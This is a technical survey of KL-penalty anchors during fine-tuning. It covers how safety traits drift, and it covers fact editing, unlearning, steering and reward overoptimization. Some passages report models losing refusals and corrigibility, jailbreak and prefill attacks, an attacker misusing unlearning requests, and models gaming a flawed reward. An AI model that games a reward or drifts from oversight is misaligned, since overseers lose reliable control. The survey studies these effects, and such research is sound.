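The strongest penalty halved the average drift, while the weakest had almost no effect and left one more score shifted than plain SFT did. Even at a β of 0.5, only 46 of the 112 scores passed the test for equivalence. These figures don't include how much mathematics or coding the models learned at each β, and a penalty that blocked learning would also reduce drift.

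The 53 indeterminate scores can't be added to the 46 equivalent ones to claim that the anchor preserved 88% of the model's alignment, because an indeterminate score may have moved by more than 5 points. Some of the tests are too small to show equivalence. The two hallucination tests have 250 questions each. If a model hallucinates on about half of them, and we treat the results before and after training as independent samples, the confidence interval for the change extends 7.4 points either way. The score would then be indeterminate even if the measured rate hadn't changed. Ruling out a 5-point change at that rate takes about 540 questions, and more after the correction Elcock and colleagues applied for testing many traits at once. The jailbreak test uses only 50 requests in three formats, while one of the stereotyping tests has over 58,000 questions, so some of the traits that SFT moved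 most have the least precise measurements.

A harmful response can rise from 1% to 5% of answers, becoming five times as common, and still count as "equivalent" because the change is within the margin. Elcock and colleagues also trained each model only once per setting, so the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs.

The two models in the sweep may also have been easier cases. Plain SFT changed their finer scores by an average of 4.68 points, compared with 8.76 across all four models. The other two probably drifted much further, and nobody knows how well an anchor would have limited their drift.

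### Good changes disappear too

Some of the drift under SFT was an improvement. Raising β reduced these improvements along with the rest of the drift, because the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) give a clear example in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, in three different orders. To protect safety, they mixed in 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked suspicious. In some runs, they trained the model on supplied answers that refused the harmful requests and helped with the rest. In others, they penalized the squared difference between the model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) and the original's. Like a KL penalty, this anchors the model to the original and is zero when the two agree.

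Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with, followed by the share of difficult but harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Tasks + matching the original | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Tasks + supplied safe answers | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
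| Tasks + both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Matching the original model prevented nearly all the damage from task training, but it also preserved each model's existing fault. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Llama had originally refused most of the difficult harmless requests. Task training largely removed this fault, but adding the anchor brought it back. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had chosen harmful prompts that the original model refused, so the anchor set contained only good behaviour, but that behaviour didn't spread to the requests the original had handled badly.

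Training on supplied answers did correct Mistral's compliance, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both problems.

### Opposite movements cancel

Of the 60 results for plain SFT, 28 rose, 30 fell and two did not change. A single "alignment score" that averaged them would have hidden most of the movement. Averaging also hides movement within a trait. The corrigibility score, for example, averages three subtests. Subtest changes ranged from −67.6 to +42.6 points, and their average size was 8.76 points, compared with 4.96 after averaging.

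*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case from harmful fine-tuning without an anchor. Across seven traits combined, Qwen3.5-9B's share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But it fell by about 18 points on questions that test whether the model declines to expand its own resources or autonomy, and by about 16 on questions about accepting oversight, though the second result was borderline. If the seven traits carry equal weight, the other five must have improved by about 3 points on average.

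### Measuring a trait inside the model

Elcock and colleagues also looked for seven of the traits in the models' internal activity. For most of them, they took pairs of similar texts with opposite behaviour, such as a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic continuation. For refusal, they compared harmful with harmless prompts. They recorded the activity at the last token of each input and averaged it over the examples of each kind. The line between the two averages gives a direction for the concept, and its length measures how strongly the model separates the two kinds of text. They made this measurement in the layer where the two groups were easiest to tell apart, and reported

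separation ratio = (distance between averages after training) / (distance before training).

A ratio below 1 means training has brought the two groups closer together. SFT reduced the distance for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left the distances nearly unchanged. The KL penalty partly restored the lost distance. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at a β of 0.05 and 0.92 at higher β.

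The table shows how the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour across the trained models.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
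| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

All seven correlations remain significant after correction for multiple tests. But the interval widths imply only about 20 trained models per concept, and these aren't independent because they came from just four starting models. SFT changed both behaviour and separation more than RLVR, which changed them very little. That difference alone could produce much of the correlation, just as the gap between GRPO and SFT did in the forgetting experiments. The sign of the correlation also differs between concepts, so a developer would need to check what a falling ratio meant for a given trait before treating it as a bad sign.

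Behaviour and internal activity can diverge during a single run. Under plain SFT, sycophancy partly recovered while the internal drift continued. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many shared features and later ones become more specific to the task. Other traits got steadily worse. Instruction following in Qwen2.5-3B was down 7.4 points at the first checkpoint of mathematics training and 11.8 at the last. Much of the drift had already appeared by the time the models learned the task, so stopping early would help less here than it did with emergent misalignment.

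*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that behaviour changed while the internal signal survived, the reverse of the sycophancy pattern. After harmless fine-tuning, a harmful prompt still raised the refusal signal through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. The paper traces the change in behaviour mainly to computation in the final layers, which a measurement at earlier layers could miss.

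Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the clearest evidence that preserving a feature does not necessarily preserve safety. They extracted a refusal direction from each model and compared it with the original model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In Mistral, task training alone gave a similarity of 0.737 and a harmful compliance rate of 69.6%. Adding supplied safe answers gave 0.718 and 1.0%, so the two models differed greatly in safety even though their refusal directions had turned almost equally far from the original's. The distance between the averages had also shrunk in both models, to 72% and 84% of the original, so the separation ratio would have changed in the same direction for both. Matching the original kept the similarity at 0.976 but left compliance at 46.7%.

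They then removed each Llama model's own refusal direction from its activations to test whether it caused refusals. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the model that had matched the original's outputs, but only 6% in the one trained on supplied answers, so refusal in the second model no longer depended much on that direction. It may have depended on a different direction or layer, since they examined only one of each.

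### Constraining weights, activity or outputs

A developer who cares about one trait could constrain it more directly. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing so in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | What it constrains | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
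| Plain SFT | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Last-layer activity on maths prompts | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Updates that raise the loss on safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Logits on safety prompts | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an estimate of how much that weight matters for safety. When the changes are very small and the weights don't interact, this approximates a KL penalty on the safety data. Its poor result here suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold, or that the penalty was too weak. The method kept harmful compliance below 9% after training on code, but coding accuracy then fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

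Dark Experience Replay uses the same logit matching that left Mistral complying with 46.7% of harmful requests in the other study. It worked far better for Alssum and colleagues because their reference model had just learned to refuse.

The version of Learning without Forgetting in the table needed no safety data. It held the model's last internal layer steady on mathematics prompts, and that layer feeds directly into the output probabilities, so this was close to an output anchor on the training data. That may explain why it succeeded where the penalty that Kaczér and colleagues applied at every fifth layer did almost nothing. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, it refused 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 14.4% for Dark Experience Replay. But when 20% of the data was harmful, its harmful compliance rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for Dark Experience Replay. The paper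 also reports identical compliance rates for Learning without Forgetting on clean data and on data with 10% harmful examples, on all three tasks tested. That may be a copying error, so the point at which the protection fails is uncertain.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, offer some theory for preferring constraints on safety data. They prove that if the model is flexible enough, a penalty on such data costs nothing in task performance except on prompts that occur in both datasets with different desired answers. The cost there is at most

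λ · Σ (share of the safety data with prompt x) · KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x),

where λ is the penalty's weight and the sum runs over the shared prompts. This fits the experiments in which an anchor on other subjects left bad medical advice intact. In their tests on LLaMA2-7B, limiting the distance the weights could move held back task learning more than a penalty on data did. Their "safety" data, however, were general instructions with good answers, so the experiment measured how well the model retained ordinary instruction training, not refusals.

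Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue for constraining weights and internal activity together. A layer's output depends on its weights and on the activity that reaches it, so to a first approximation its drift is the sum of a term for each:

change in output ∝ W₀ · Δh + ΔW · h₀,

where W₀ and h₀ are the original weights and incoming activity. Holding only one of them steady leaves the other term free. The argument against weight constraints is weaker than it looks, because a prompt's activity can't change unless weights in some earlier layer do. It applies to methods that leave some layers free or let small changes accumulate.

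Peng and colleagues' method removes the part of each weight update that would affect the layer's response to harmful prompts, and penalizes changes in the features a sparse autoencoder links to refusal. Averaged over three tasks, it reduced Llama-2-7B's share of unsafe responses from 52% after plain SFT to 11%, with the same task accuracy. Either constraint alone outperformed most of the other defences, and the combination did best. The comparison didn't include a KL anchor, so the results don't show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

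A KL penalty can target a single trait. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on all tokens either failed to protect refusals or stopped the model from learning the task. They compared a chat model with its pretrained version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, such as "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the pretrained model cut successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had no such effect. They therefore penalized only tokens like these during fine-tuning, giving more weight to the ones most closely tied to safety. Attacks then succeeded 6–9% of the time on one benchmark and 14–30% on another, with task accuracy close to that of plain fine-tuning. A penalty on refusal tokens can't be expected to protect truthfulness or corrigibility, which would need penalties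 on their own characteristic tokens, if such tokens exist.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

All these methods protect a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses them. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to build protection into the model before fine-tuning. They first trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K across a wide range of settings with no KL penalty. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved away from their starting points, although larger models lost less. Most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting point. At around 0.3, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model.

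Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), trains the model to keep its reward even if later training changes it in the worst possible way within a fixed KL distance ρ, averaged over prompts. The worst change has a familiar form. It multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, which is the formula for the ideal correction with the sign of the reward reversed. A larger ρ corresponds to a smaller λ. Substituting this worst case into the objective leaves something the developer can compute from the model's own responses:

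robust reward = −λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) ).

Suppose one model gets a reward of 0.9 for every response, while another gets 1 for 90% of its responses and 0 for the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but a change of 0.02 nats could lower the second model's average to 0.835 by making its bad responses more common. No reweighting of the first model's responses can lower its average. With λ at 0.2, the robust reward is 0.90 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. For small ρ, the worst-case reward is roughly the average minus √(2ρ · variance), so FRPO in effect rewards consistency. As λ grows, FRPO approaches GRPO.

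The guarantee is weaker in practice than the derivation suggests. In the formula, ρ is the divergence of the whole response, but Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ using per-token divergences. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 4 nats. Raising the rate of a bad answer from 10% to 100% takes only 2.3 nats, so ordinary fine-tuning can make changes large enough to override any trait that isn't perfectly consistent.

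FRPO still helped considerably. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO, and both models scored 73% on MATH500. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model, with λ at 2, fell only to 64.5%. Their coding scores were practically the same. In the safety experiments, FRPO models also refused more harmful requests than GRPO models after fine-tuning on GSM8K or general instructions, and they learned the new task at least as well. GRPO had the higher safety reward while the divergence was small, since it was trained to maximize average reward, but FRPO overtook it as the divergence grew.

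## How well do anchors contain edits to particular facts, knowledge or responses?

For some corrections, the developer can name exactly what should change, such as an outdated fact, knowledge the model should lose, or a way of responding to certain requests. The developer can then leave that target out of the anchor prompts so the KL penalty doesn't oppose the correction. Choosing which prompts to include is harder, because changing one fact should also change some others.

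### ROME and MEND

Suppose a model believes that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, and a developer wants it to answer Inter Miami. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for such edits called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes a single weight matrix W in a middle layer, treating the matrix as a lookup table in which an input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value). The edit takes three steps:

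1. **Find the key.** The software runs 20 short texts ending in "Lionel Messi" through the model and averages the matrix's input at the last token of the name. This average is k*.
2. **Find the new value.** With the weights still unchanged, the software searches for an output vector v* that makes the model name Inter Miami as Messi's team. The search also penalizes the reverse KL from the original model's predictions after "Lionel Messi is a", so that the model still describes him as a footballer.
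3. **Change the matrix.** The software updates W so that k* retrieves v*, with as little disturbance as possible to other keys.

The third step changes the output for any other key k by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C describes how the layer's inputs vary across Wikipedia text. The fraction is 1 for Messi's own key. If it is 0.3 for a teammate, the teammate's output moves by 30% of the edit. The KL term doesn't directly limit this leakage, because its only prompt is about Messi.

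Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, used the penalty differently. Their method, MEND, trains small editor networks that turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one example into a change to the model's weights. After each practice edit, training minimises

c · (−ln π_edited(new answer | reworded question)) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_edited),

where c sets the weight of the edit. The KL is computed on a randomly drawn input, which is very probably unrelated to the edit. A trained editor then makes new edits in a single step with no penalty, so the anchor affects them only through what the editor learned.

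MEND did almost no damage in tests on random facts. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% correctly before an edit and 24.1% after. Meng and colleagues then built CounterFact, a dataset that tests closely related subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. Before editing, the model preferred the right answer to the edited one on 78.1% of these neighbouring prompts. This fell to 75.4% after ROME edits and 37.9% after MEND edits. MEND's penalty had covered random inputs, but the damage appeared on prompts close to the edit. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) used a harder version of CounterFact and found substantial unintended changes from ROME too.

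### One fact, three outcomes

The Messi edit should also change the model's answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) tested such logical consequences, counting only successful edits and related facts the model knew beforehand. Average accuracy for the weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, by 29 points over ROME on a 7B LLaMA model. Later methods such as *PropMEND* (2025) train the editor to make its edits carry over to questions that combine several facts.

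A KL penalty doesn't help an edit spread, and it will hinder the spread if the anchor prompts include a question whose answer should change, such as where Messi lives. Incomplete spread can also be less obvious. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on an updated fact may give the new answer but accept both the old and new answers when asked to check them.

The edit can also leak into facts that should stay the same, such as Messi's nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for five editing methods on GPT-J, an older 6B model. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The method that correctly changed the most facts (68.2%) also leaked least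 (54.5%), so spreading an edit further didn't always increase leakage.

Leakage can reach far beyond the edited subject. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked 432,562 facts into a network in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They fine-tuned models on one false fact at a time, using 150 question-and-answer pairs about it and 500 unrelated ones. Of the facts Qwen3.5-9B had previously answered correctly, it got wrong 93.9% of those one link away and 74.6% of those five links away. Facts five links apart have little to do with each other, so some of these errors probably come from general damage to the model. The team checked for such damage with only 50 unrelated questions, which could miss a moderate decline.

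Facts were more likely to become wrong if their answer was an entity that many other facts also mention. The correlation between name similarity and becoming wrong was only 0.05.

The third possible outcome is a loss of general ability, which is easy to miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested the model on facts about other subjects. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

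| Editing method | MMLU | Accuracy with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT (ROME for many facts at once) | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

The cautious LoRA edits left MMLU scores unchanged but made the model worse at judging which document to rely on. It tended to keep its own answers too often, while the MEMIT model became too quick to accept what documents said. Random weight changes as large as the LoRA edits did almost no harm, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage. Reducing sycophancy can also put a model's ability to judge documents at risk.

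Three of Anand's five combinations of model and method fell to chance accuracy on MMLU. The standard tests of the edits did not detect this drop. Edit success was still 100%, and neighbouring facts appeared intact.

### Thousands of edits

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced part of ROME's collapse under repeated editing to an avoidable error in its implementation. But small disturbances also add up, and *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) linked the loss of general ability to the edited matrix moving steadily further from its original state.

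AlphaEdit is designed to avoid this by allowing only weight changes that have no effect on the keys of facts to be preserved. The protection would be complete if the method used the exact keys. But as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains, it estimates them from a finite sample, so each edit slightly affects the preserved facts and these effects accumulate.

Storing new facts outside the model's main weights is safer. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores them in a separate memory, and unrelated knowledge remained largely intact after 5,000 edits. *MedKIT* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that methods that edit weights directly caused strong leakage and broad loss of ability, while methods that retrieve the new facts or put them in the prompt caused negligible loss.

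Fine-tuning can also do better than the early methods did. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through stories in five successive batches, with only a modest loss of earlier edits and no drop in MMLU score. Given Anand's results, though, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that nothing else was lost.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. The simplest version trains the model to make the answers in a "forget set" less likely, while a KL penalty holds its predictions steady on a "retain set". It minimises

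average of ln π(y | x) on the forget set + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the retain set.

The first term has no lower limit. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by another 6.9, even though the model already rarely gave that answer. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability, and only the retain term directly opposes the side effects.

Papers differ on the direction of the penalty. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls forward KL the standard choice, while *CALIBURN* (2026) presents reverse KL as the widely used form. Both cite the same 2024 paper for these claims. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes replacing the KL term with ordinary training on the retain set, a form of replay.

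A model can keep a good score on the retain set while losing knowledge that the set doesn't cover. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) demonstrates this with an attacker who requests the removal of permitted items, chosen because the model represents them similarly to other knowledge the attacker wants to damage. On average, the score on the targeted knowledge fell by 0.331, while the retain-set score changed by only 0.082. Random removal requests lowered the score on the same knowledge by 0.052. The harm depended on how much the requests overlapped with the target, not on how many items they covered.

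Ordinary unlearning has a milder version of this problem. *RA²* (2026) describes models that still answer plain retain-set questions but become unreliable when a harmless question mentions something close to the forgotten topic. For example, a model that has unlearned one novelist's books might give a poor answer to a question comparing that novelist with another.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared answers before and after unlearning and found that, within the retain set, answers changed most on the examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal activity. An average over a retain set of mostly distant topics would therefore understate the harm to these examples. The paper's remedy is to train on the nearby examples more often.

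### Steering

Steering changes a model's responses by adding a vector to its internal activity, without changing its weights. The vector can be the difference between the average activity for good and bad responses. Developers can vary its strength, but a strong vector also makes ordinary answers worse. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) therefore first trained the model to tolerate steering. Their method, KL-then-steer, applies random steering vectors during training and minimises the reverse KL between the steered model and the unsteered original on ordinary questions.

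If this training worked equally well on every prompt, it would cancel the steering completely. The steering still worked on jailbreak prompts because the training questions hardly resembled them. The method therefore relies on the anchor's protection not extending to the requests where the developer wants a change.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers.

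| Model | Steering | Jailbreak success | Prefill attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | Strong | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | None | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | Strong | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety fine-tuning | None | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

With strong steering, KL training recovered half a point of answer quality at the same attack rates, but more than a point of the loss remained. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked better against jailbreaks and hardly reduced quality. KL-then-steer also helped with sycophancy. When Stickland and colleagues added a vector against it, the same model's preference for answers suggested by the user fell by 45%, and its accuracy rose.

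A later paper, *Steering Externalities* (2026), found that even harmless steering can weaken safety. Steering a model towards compliance, or just towards answering in JSON format, made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The KL divergence from the unsteered model was highest in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally begins.

Developers can also apply the penalty to steering vectors. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses vectors that maximise reward minus a reverse-KL penalty, the same objective as in KL-penalized reinforcement learning. It uses a simpler approximation of the divergence because the exact gradient is too noisy.

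In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a replacement for part of the steered layer, using examples of what steering should change and what it should leave alone. For vectors fitted only to the target behaviour, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests on unseen safety datasets from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma-3-4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma-3-12B.

### Edits with and without the penalty

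The most direct tests of the penalty come from factual editing. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) fine-tuned one matrix on 3,000 facts and computed the KL on the edit prompts. To keep the penalty from opposing the edit, they removed the new answer's token from both models' predictions, then rescaled the remaining probabilities and compared them.

Suppose the original model gives Paris Saint-Germain 90%, Barcelona 9% and Inter Miami 1%, and the edit changes these to 13.6%, 1.4% and 85%. The full forward KL is 1.82 nats, all of it due to the intended change. The KL computed without the new answer is zero, because Paris Saint-Germain is still ten times as likely as Barcelona. A second term applies the ordinary KL to predictions within the question. Training stops raising an answer's probability once it reaches a threshold, normally 85%.

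The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact. General ability, an average over five benchmarks, was 62.1 before editing.

| KL penalty | New fact given when reworded | Unrelated predictions kept | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| Answer term only | 52.1% | 41.3% | 60.7 |
| Full KL on the answer only | 53.7% | 32.9% | 57.7 |
| Question term only | 52.7% | 9.2% | 60.8 |
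| None | 61.7% | 2.0% | 44.2 |
| Both terms, threshold near 100% | 62.4% | 19.5% | 57.7 |

Part of the improvement in the first row comes from a weaker edit, since the model gave the new fact less often when the question was reworded. The last row is a fairer comparison with the run without the penalty, because the two did about equally well on reworded questions. The penalty still preserved far more unrelated predictions and most of the model's general ability, although four fifths of the unrelated predictions changed. On another dataset, ZsRE, the model kept about 60% of unrelated predictions after 150,000 edits, compared with roughly 30% for standard fine-tuning of the same matrix.

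Zhang and colleagues tested separate anchor prompts with a forward-KL penalty (β = 0.1). They made 100 edits at once and used 100 anchor facts of different kinds. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, on questions that share no entities with the edits or the anchors.

| Model and dataset | No anchor | Popular facts | Random facts | Rare facts | Facts similar to the edits |
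|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, CounterFact | 89.9% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, CounterFact | 76.5% | 55.7% | 68.5% | 65.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MQuAKE | 89.7% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, MQuAKE | 9.3% | 6.2% | 35.1% | 17.5% | 8.2% |

Popular facts were the best anchors every time, possibly because the model uses the same internal pathways to recall many other facts. Random anchors nearly quadrupled the damage to Gemma on MQuAKE. Repeat runs would show whether the anchors or unstable training caused this, but a developer can't assume a KL penalty is harmless.

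Similar facts did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested distant facts. This may not contradict the advice to train on examples near the forget set, because the unlearning studies found the worst damage close to that set. A retain set may therefore need both popular facts and near neighbours, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor the unlearning studies tested that combination.

These comparisons support the claim that a well-chosen penalty preserves more unrelated facts, and in Jeong and colleagues' experiment it did so even when the edits were equally effective on reworded questions. The comparisons didn't measure whether the penalty helps carry an edit through to its logical consequences or preserves the model's judgement of evidence.

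## What if the reward or data used for the correction is itself wrong?

Even a correct reward can cause drift, because traits that accompany good responses become more common along with them. A wrong reward also moves the model towards responses that nobody wants. Besides limiting drift, the KL penalty is meant to limit this harm, which was one of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for using it on language models.

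Suppose the reward for the vitamin prompt mistakenly scores agreeing with the user 0.5 higher than correcting them, the kind of error that Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. If the reference model agrees 40% of the time, the ideal model with β at 0.5 agrees 64% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees only 42% of the time, so the stronger penalty prevents most of the harm. But on another prompt, where the reward rightly favours correction by 0.5, corrections rise only from 60% to 62% under the same penalty.

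Mistakes in training examples work in a similar way. If SFT includes a forward-KL penalty on the same prompts, the ideal model is a weighted average of the examples and the reference:

π = (distribution of the examples + β · π_ref) / (1 + β).

Suppose every training example corrects the user, but one in ten also cites an invented study. The reference model corrects the user 20% of the time and invents a study 1% of the time. With β at 1, the ideal model corrects the user 60% of the time and invents a study 5.5% of the time. The penalty halves the increase in both corrections and invented studies.

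### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training on a flawed reward goes on too long, which they call overoptimization. Paying people to judge every version of a model would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3 models to score well on a smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

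The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the model moved steadily further from its starting point. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model, the change in the gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaked. A model that was at its best at 10 nats would be no better than the original at 74. The formula probably fails near zero, so it can't guide a gentle correction of a fraction of a nat.

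Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance, so a reward learned from a few hundred judgements may be too inaccurate to guide a correction. Making the trained model larger hardly changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, not on the size of the penalty. A penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping training early would have. At a given KL, runs with a penalty scored higher on the flawed training reward but no better on the gold score, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen an improvement that wasn't real.

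They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of model and reward model. The result also concerns only the quality that the gold model measures, so the penalty could still have protected other behaviour better than early stopping did. PPO's trust region seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

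Their formula suggests that replacing the reward model partway through would help more. If a run covers the same total distance in k equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh judgements, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · ln k. At the distance where a single-stage run peaks, three stages would slightly more than double the improvement. This assumes a and b stay the same in every stage and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test these assumptions.

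*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for response length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Models with a small KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore still let a model learn the crude part of a reward, such as "longer is better", before it learns anything subtler.

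### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Gao and colleagues' curves come from particular reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what a KL penalty can guarantee for any reward. They write the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and find that the guarantee depends on how often the error is extremely large.

A KL penalty may not protect against an error in the reward if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some model achieves that reward within that limit. When the error causes the heavy tail, that model can be no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart,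 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the error in the reference model's responses is independent of their usefulness and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The new model raises the frequency of responses with errors above some chosen t to 1/t^0.8, without otherwise changing the relative odds of responses.

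| Chosen t | Responses above t, reference | Responses above t, new model | Rise in average reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6 | 2.1 | 0.66 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 251 | 6.0 | 0.057 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 63,000 | 24 | 0.00047 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 16 million | 95 | 0.000003 nats |

The reward grows without limit down the table, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Average usefulness in every row is the same as in the reference model, because the new model selects responses only by their error. Increasing β doesn't help, since the reward minus the penalty still grows without limit. The formula for the ideal correction also fails, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β.

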